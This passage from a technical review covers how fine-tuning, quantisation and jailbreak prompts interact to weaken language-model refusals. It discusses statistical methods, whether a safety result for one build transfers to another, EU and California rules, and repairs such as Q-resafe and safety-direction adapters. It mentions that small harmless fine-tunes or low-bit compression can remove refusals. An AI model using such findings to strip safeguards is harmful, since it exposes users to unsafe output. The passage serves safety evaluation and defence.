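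Their simulations suggest that this method could fail for quantised builds. Half the simulated prompts had language-specific shifts in difficulty. When the shifts made prompts harder as often as easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors were affected prompts. When every shift made prompts harder, 60% were, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. If quantisation weakens refusals on half of all requests and rarely strengthens them, a researcher could choose mainly affected requests as anchors.

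Item response theory also needs far more data than a contrast. Zhang and colleagues had up to 610 replies for each prompt in each language, but their 61 configurations were not independent, because some were the same base model at different sampling settings. An experiment with 18 builds and one reply to each prompt could estimate the general interaction but not a separate one for every request. A simpler mixed regression is enough to estimate the general one. The version of item response theory without α is a mixed logistic regression with random intercepts for models and prompts.

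### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Suppose a researcher measures the interaction in ten base models but tests some much less than others. Separate analyses give erratic results for the poorly tested models, while combining all the data hides real differences between models. A hierarchical Bayesian regression uses partial pooling, a compromise between the two. It treats the ten interactions as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's mean and spread along with each model's interaction.

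In the simplest case, the estimate for one base model is

w × its own contrast + (1 − w) × the mean contrast, with w = T² / (T² + s²)

where T is the standard deviation of the true contrasts between models and s is the standard error for this model. Take a mean contrast of +2 points and T = 3. A model with a measured contrast of +12 and a standard error of 6 has w = 0.2, so its estimate falls to +4. With a standard error of 1.5, w = 0.8 and the estimate is +10.

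Pooling suits contrasts that vary moderately around a common value, but it can shrink a real exception too far. In the AQUA-LLM study, quantisation without fine-tuning raised the ASR of two models by more than 70 points and of the other four by 9 to 18. A normal distribution fits this split poorly. The researcher should report T as well as the mean, because a mean near zero could come from ten negligible interactions or from large ones in opposite directions.

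Several tools and studies already use this approach. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, is a general framework for evaluations with nested data and expensive tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a Bayesian mixed regression to 29,923 results from 54 models, nine benchmarks and 13 scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent). The regression includes a term for how well a particular model and scaffold work together on a particular benchmark. Replacing benchmark and scaffold with fine-tuning dataset and quantisation method would give a regression for the interactions discussed here.

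Researchers can also test whether pooling helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with five laboratory tasks, used cross-validation to choose between regressions that analysed the tasks separately and regressions that partially pooled them. The researchers then used the chosen regression to predict each participant's success and calculated risk ratios from the predictions. With a Bayesian logistic regression, researchers would use the predictions in the same way to calculate differences in percentage points, with an interval for each.

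Bayesian methods are particularly useful when there are few groups. With only three or four fine-tuning runs, ordinary mixed-regression software may estimate the variance between runs as exactly zero, which makes the intervals too narrow. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic short-answer scoring, refitted its most complex regression in Bayesian form to avoid such overconfidence. A prior keeps the variance above zero, but with so few runs the result can depend heavily on that prior, so repeating the analysis with a different prior is sensible.

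NIST, the US standards institute, compared mixed-effects regressions with regression-free estimates of benchmark accuracy. The two methods gave similar estimates when the regressions suited the data. The regressions estimated uncertainty more efficiently, but they rest on more assumptions. If a regression disagrees sharply with a contrast calculated directly from the data, the researcher should find out why before relying on either.

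### Showing that an interaction is negligible

A non-significant interaction coefficient does not show that two changes combine additively. An and colleagues describe their open Qwen3 models as nearly additive because the interaction coefficients for giving in to a wrong answer were close to zero and rarely significant. But the coefficient for one model, Qwen3-14B, was +0.14, which under their coding is a ratio of odds ratios of about 1.8 and not negligible.

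An equivalence test checks whether the interaction is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. Kaya's rule for comparing two builds requires the 90% interval to lie inside the margin, which is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. If the margin is ±5 points and the estimated contrast is +1, a standard error of 2 gives an interval from −2.3 to +4.3, so the researcher can call the interaction negligible. A standard error of 3 gives −3.9 to +5.9, which extends beyond the margin, so the result is inconclusive.

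The Bayesian counterpart is a region of practical equivalence, and the researcher calculates how much of the contrast's posterior probability falls inside it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which compares ways of combining human and AI judgements, uses a region of ±1 percentage point. In a jailbreak experiment, this would take about 25 times as many requests as a region of ±5 percentage points.

The margin also has to suit the rates. If all four rates are below 2%, the contrast is always smaller than 4 points, so it will always fall within a margin of ±5 points. A ratio could still reveal a large interaction. With rates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2% and 1.6%, the contrast is only 1.3 points, but the combined rate is four times what multiplying the risk ratios predicts.

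### Testing many combinations

Testing three fine-tuning datasets with four quantisation formats on two kinds of prompt gives 24 contrasts for each base model. If none of the interactions existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 71%.

Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Temkit counted 22 main tests (one overall, 12 for individual models and nine for subgroups) and so required a p-value below 0.0023. After correction, ten of the 12 language models showed a significant effect. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives with more power, by testing the smallest p-value against the strictest threshold and relaxing it for each larger p-value.

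Both methods can be too strict when the tests share data, as contrasts do if they use the same requests or original model. Arawjo recommends intervals wide enough to hold simultaneously that also account for this dependence. Given enough requests, a bootstrap can provide them because it recalculates all the contrasts together from each resample. In an exploratory search, the researcher may prefer to limit the expected share of discoveries that are false, then test the most promising combinations on new requests.

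If the researcher fixes one main contrast in advance and reports the other tests as exploratory, the main contrast needs no correction for them. Partial pooling also reduces the multiple-comparisons problem, because it pulls extreme results from small samples towards the mean. Neither approach removes bias in the judge's verdicts. Arawjo shows that tests on uncorrected judge scores can produce false findings even when the judge agrees closely with humans, so the researcher has to correct for judge error before fitting any of these regressions.

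| Question | Data needed | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Do the changes interact in these particular builds? | The same requests in every cell | Contrast in percentage points, with a bootstrap over requests |
| Do their odds ratios multiply? | The same, with harmful and safe replies in every cell | Logistic regression with errors clustered by request |
| Do their risk ratios multiply? | Rates well below 100% | Log-binomial regression, or Poisson regression with robust errors |
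| Would another fine-tuning run give the same result? | Several runs, each with a quantised copy | Mixed regression with a run-specific interaction |
| How much does the interaction vary between base models? | Several base models, tested in the same way | Hierarchical Bayesian regression with partial pooling |
| What if one cell has no harmful replies? | More requests, or harder ones | Contrast in percentage points, then penalised or Bayesian logistic regression |
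| How does the interaction grow with compression and training? | Several bit widths and training lengths, including none | Dose regression, with curves if damage is sudden |
| Which requests cause it? | Many builds and repeated replies to each request | Item response model with request-by-build terms |
| Is it small enough to ignore? | Enough requests and runs for a narrow interval | Equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance |
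| Which of many combinations interact? | One contrast for each combination | Simultaneous intervals or Holm's method, then a test on new requests |

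## When a safety result for one version holds for another

Nobody can run a full factorial experiment on every model they release, so much safety testing relies on the inference that if the original, fine-tuned and quantised versions each pass, a version with both changes should pass too. Whether it does depends on the size of the interaction between the two changes and on how far below the limit the tested versions were.

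Suppose that a developer accepts an ASR of up to 10%. The original model has an ASR of 2%, the fine-tuned version 4% and the quantised version 3%. If I is the interaction contrast, rearranging its formula gives

p11 = p10 + p01 − p00 + I = 4 + 3 − 2 + I = 5 + I

The combined version passes if I is at most 5 points. The inference therefore has four premises:

- The three measured rates are accurate, for the prompts and harms that matter.
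- Each change alone adds little to the ASR.
- The interaction is smaller than the remaining allowance, here 5 points.
- The tested versions contain the same changes as the released one, including the training run, quantisation format and order.

The table shows what happens to the third premise under different interactions.

| Interaction | Original | Fine-tuned | Quantised | Both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
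| Small (+1) | 2% | 4% | 3% | 6% | Passes, as inferred |
| Large (+9) | 2% | 4% | 3% | 14% | Fails, although every separate test passed |
| Crossover (+7) | 4% | 6% | 3% | 12% | Fails, although quantisation alone lowered the ASR |

In the large interaction, quantisation reduces safety in both models, so a stricter limit for the separate tests might have given enough protection. The crossover is harder to guard against because the separate test shows an effect in the wrong direction. A crossover can also run the other way, as in AQUA-LLM's averages, where relying on the separate tests would mean rejecting a combination that was safer than predicted.

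Measurement error reduces the allowance for interaction. If each of the three rates comes from a separate set of 400 requests, the 95% interval around the 5% prediction runs from about 2% to 8%, leaving only 2 points for the interaction. A jailbreak prompt reduces the allowance further. If the prompt alone raises the original's ASR to 6%, the additive prediction for all three changes is 4 + 3 + 6 − 2 × 2 = 9%. If the changes instead add up on a normally distributed refusal margin, the ASR is 14%. The combination then fails even though each change passes alone and none alters another's effect on the margin.

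### An evaluation of a different build

Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues that an evaluation is valid only for the build it tested. A developer may test a model at full precision and then ship a compressed copy. He wants evaluations to record the precision and configuration of the tested build, and to include open-ended questions in more than one language.

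He bases his argument on his own study, *QuantiBias*, in which he tested Qwen3.6-27B at several levels of compression with the same prompts and sampling settings. The last row of the table shows how often Claude Sonnet 5, a judge model from another company, found a stereotype in the model's answers to open-ended questions.

| Measure | 16 bits per weight | 5.24 bits | 2.79 bits | 1.13 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
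| Refusal of direct harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 33.2% | 33.0% | 33.4% | 34.0% |
| Unbiased multiple-choice answers | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Stereotypes in open-ended answers | Not tested | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |

In the first row, refusal of direct requests barely changed, even at about one bit per weight, which is evidence that a safety result can carry over. The last row shows that a good refusal score is a poor guide to stereotyping, but it can't show that compression caused the stereotypes, because Ferrara did not run that test at full precision. His claim that compressed models reach users "measurably more biased" therefore needs other evidence. Some comes from a second benchmark, CEB, where the rate of biased continuations rose from 13.5% to 23.0% between the 5.24-bit and 2.79-bit builds, with about 960 prompts each.

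The choice of judge affected the results more than compression did. Claude found stereotypes in 24% to 27% of the open-ended answers, while a smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, found them in only 4.2% to 7.8% of the same answers. This is a problem for the first premise, since two laboratories using different judges could reach different verdicts on the same build.

Ferrara's study reports that the labels of mixed-precision builds overstate compression, because a "4-bit" file holds 5.24 bits per weight and a "2-bit" file 2.79. His article mistakenly claims that precision labels understate compression by a factor of three to 14. Those factors match the reduction from 16 bits to 5.24 and 1.13. His recommendation still holds, because a label such as "4-bit" doesn't identify the build.

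The study compressed models without further fine-tuning, and its main results give refusal rates only for direct requests. So it supports applying the original model's refusal result to its compressed copy in only one of the eight cells, p010.

### Testing every build or testing by class

The best argument against testing every build is that there are too many. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) counted about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If each derivative came in five quantised formats, there would be 13,500 builds. Sending each build SORRY-Bench's 440 requests in two wordings would produce almost 12 million replies to judge.

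Testing by risk class takes far less work. A tester groups builds that should behave alike, for example by base model, training data and quantisation format, and tests a random sample from each group. If 59 randomly chosen builds all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the group would pass. The required sample is almost the same for a group of 500 as for one of 13,500. However, a 5% failure rate in a group of 13,500 would still leave 675 unsafe builds, and one of them could have more users than all the others together. Sampling popular builds more heavily reduces that risk.

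Defining the classes is the harder problem. Han and Takahashi tested seven fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The versions' safety scores (100 minus the average ASR) ranged from 14 points below the original instruction-tuned model's to 6 points above. The tasks and safety notes on the models' description pages did not predict these differences well. Comparing each model's refusal direction with the original's did not help much either. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 within the Llama family, but it was only weakly associated with the overall loss of performance.

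Quantisation format may be a better basis for a class. None of the 22 GGUF builds at about four bits or more in Kadadekar's audit was a hidden danger. But those builds came from only six models, and even if they were independent, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 13%. The audit also did not test whether the format stays safe after fine-tuning, which a developer would need to know before treating fine-tuned GGUF builds as one low-risk class.

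A reasonable compromise is to use class results for routine releases and test the final build when the allowance is small, the format has a poor record or the training data are unknown. Kadadekar's refusal-wording screen could help select builds for a full test. Testers could also concentrate on borderline requests, because Hua and colleagues found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely as confident ones to change after quantisation. A short list of such requests would reveal changes efficiently, but its ASR would not represent the ASR for ordinary requests.

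### What the law requires after a change

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, someone who modifies or fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes a provider, with a provider's legal duties, only in exceptional circumstances. The modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The European Commission treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, so the threshold for modifying one is at least a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. The law firm Freshfields says a modifier who cannot estimate the original model's training compute should use a third of 10²³ as the threshold, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

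Very small changes can remove refusals without approaching this threshold. Guo and colleagues undid a Llama model's safety training with 100 harmless examples. If each example had 200 tokens and the 8-billion-parameter model saw it ten times, the training would take about 10¹⁶ operations, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. This is less than a three-millionth of the threshold. Post-training quantisation needs little or no training, so it would not normally reach the threshold either.

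Freshfields describes the legal test as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines presume such a change from the amount of compute used, although a small fine-tuning run that removed most refusals might also seem to meet the test. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that when a modifier crosses the compute threshold, their duties usually cover only the modification. These duties include documentation, a summary of the training data and a copyright policy. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

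The compute threshold does not apply to the original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, the provider's later development of a model, including fine-tuning, remains part of its lifecycle. The provider's duties therefore continue after release. But neither this rule nor the threshold depends on whether the changed build has passed its own safety test.

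California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also describe how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The developer's own criteria therefore largely determine whether a compressed copy needs a report. A company that fine-tunes a small open model falls outside the law. Ferrara cites both SB 53 and the AI Act to argue that evaluations should specify the deployed configuration.

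### Repairs that restore or preserve refusal

Developers can also try to repair an unsafe build or protect its refusals during quantisation. A repair is another change to the model, so it can interact with the changes already made. Adding it to fine-tuning, quantisation and jailbreak prompts doubles the number of combinations to test from eight to 16. Even a mitigation that leaves the weights unchanged may not transfer. In *QuantiBias*, reasoning before answering roughly halved Qwen3.6-27B's stereotype rate, as scored by the smaller judge, but a 4-bit Gemma-4-31B gave 18 stereotyped answers out of 480 with or without it.

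Q-resafe, from Chen and colleagues, repairs a model after quantisation. The researchers send the same prompts to the full-precision and quantised models, mark the full-precision reply as preferred, and train the quantised model on the pairs with DPO. They update only the weights that score highest on

importance = |weight × gradient of the loss|

averaged over a calibration set. For a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on harmless conversations, the ASR was 42.2% without the repair and 1.8% with it, close to the original's 0.3%. Chen and colleagues aim to change only a small, safety-critical share of the weights, but the 1.8% result required updating the top 60%. Updating 20% left an ASR of 13.9%.

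Q-resafe needs a safe model to imitate. If fine-tuning in 16 bits damages a model's refusals before the developer quantises it, the full-precision version will supply harmful replies marked as preferred. Chen and colleagues suggest using another well-aligned model when the original is unavailable, which could also avoid this problem.

Critical weight protection stores the most safety-relevant weights in 16 bits and rounds the rest to four. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* scores each weight as

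SafeScore = I_safe − β · I_gen

where each I is the average squared gradient, for safety examples and general examples respectively, and β sets the balance between them. The method adds a similar score for fairness and protects the weights with the highest totals. The paper reports that this reduces the damage to both fairness and safety without retraining, and that quantisation harmed safety most outside English.

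Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea with AWQ. At a sampling temperature of 0.95, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 29.8% at full precision, 37.1% after ordinary 4-bit AWQ and 30.6% when the safety-critical weights stayed in 16 bits. Protecting weights this way can prevent damage from rounding, but it cannot restore refusals that fine-tuning has already removed.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, change what the quantisation software tries to preserve. They adjust the model before rounding by minimising

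loss = D(chat model, quantised model) − 0.75 × D(pretrained model, quantised model)

D measures how far apart two models' token probabilities are. The first term uses the 500 tokens with the highest probability under the chat model, and the second uses the 500 on which the chat and pretrained models differ most. Together, the terms move the quantised model towards the chat model and away from the pretrained model, which has had no safety training.

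With this method, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench at 4-bit weights and activations, compared with 57.5% for the best rival method and 62.6% at full precision. For Qwen2-7B, the gain over the best rival was only 0.3 points. SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions, so these scores don't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A developer who applied the method to a further fine-tuned model would also have to choose between the fine-tuned model as the target, which might be unsafe, and the original chat model, which would pull the result away from the new skill.

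*Q-realign* deals more directly with fine-tuning followed by quantisation. The researchers first train a simple linear classifier for each layer of the original model to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then quantise the fine-tuned model so that its activations on harmless prompts stay close to their previous values, while those on harmful prompts move further onto the harmful side of the classifier's boundary. For harmful prompts, the loss is

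log(1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the layer's activation, and w and b define the boundary. The loss falls as the activation moves further onto the harmful side, where the original model would be more likely to refuse.

To test the Q-realign repair, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca data containing 0% to 20% harmful examples. The average harmful score was 37.3% without a repair, 12.7% with the best competing method and 7.6% with Q-realign. Q-realign lowered average task accuracy by only 0.7 points. It used 8-bit weights and activations, while the comparison models stayed in floating point. The experiment did not include an ordinary 8-bit version of each fine-tuned model, so it cannot fully separate the effect of the repair from that of quantisation.

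Han and Takahashi patch fine-tuned models without retraining them. They compare the original instruction-tuned model's average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts, and use the difference as a safety direction v in each layer. To the matrices W that write into that layer's state, they add

ΔW = λ · v · (vᵀW)

With λ = 0.2, the part of the output along v becomes 20% larger and the rest stays the same. One such adapter can serve many models fine-tuned from the same base.

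Across eight Llama-3.2-1B derivatives, including the base model before instruction tuning, the adapter raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original's 55.8. An overall score, which also covers cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability, rose by 2.3 points on average but fell for three of the eight. In four larger Qwen derivatives, safety rose by 5.6 points while the over-refusal score worsened by 7.6. These gains also depend on the judge. The three judge models all agreed on only 22.4% of items, and using a single judge could change whether safety appeared to rise or fall.

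The table shows which changes the main test of each method covered.

| Method | Further fine-tuning | Quantisation | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-resafe | Yes, during or after quantisation | Yes | Plain harmful requests |
| Critical weight protection | No | Yes | Safety tests that include robustness to attack |
| Contrastive-loss quantisation | No, only standard chat models | Yes | Multiple-choice questions |
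| Q-realign | Yes | Yes, 8-bit | Plain harmful requests |
| Safety direction adapter | Yes | No | Plain requests and fixed jailbreak prompts |

None of these main tests combined fine-tuning, quantisation and jailbreak prompts. Han and Takahashi's test of the safety direction adapter came close, but they pooled jailbreak prompts with plain requests in the safety score and did not test attacks optimised against the patched model.

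Quantising a patched model could also weaken the patch. Each internal state of Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers. If v is unrelated to the model's individual weights, the patch changes a typical weight by about 0.2 / √2048, or 0.4%, of the weights' standard deviation. A 4-bit grid step is roughly 75 times as large as that change. Like other small updates, the patch should roughly keep its average effect if the developer applies it before quantising, but not if they add it to already quantised weights and round the result to the same grid. Loading the patch as a separate 16-bit adapter avoids this loss, but the developer still needs to test the complete build with plain, jailbreak and harmless prompts.
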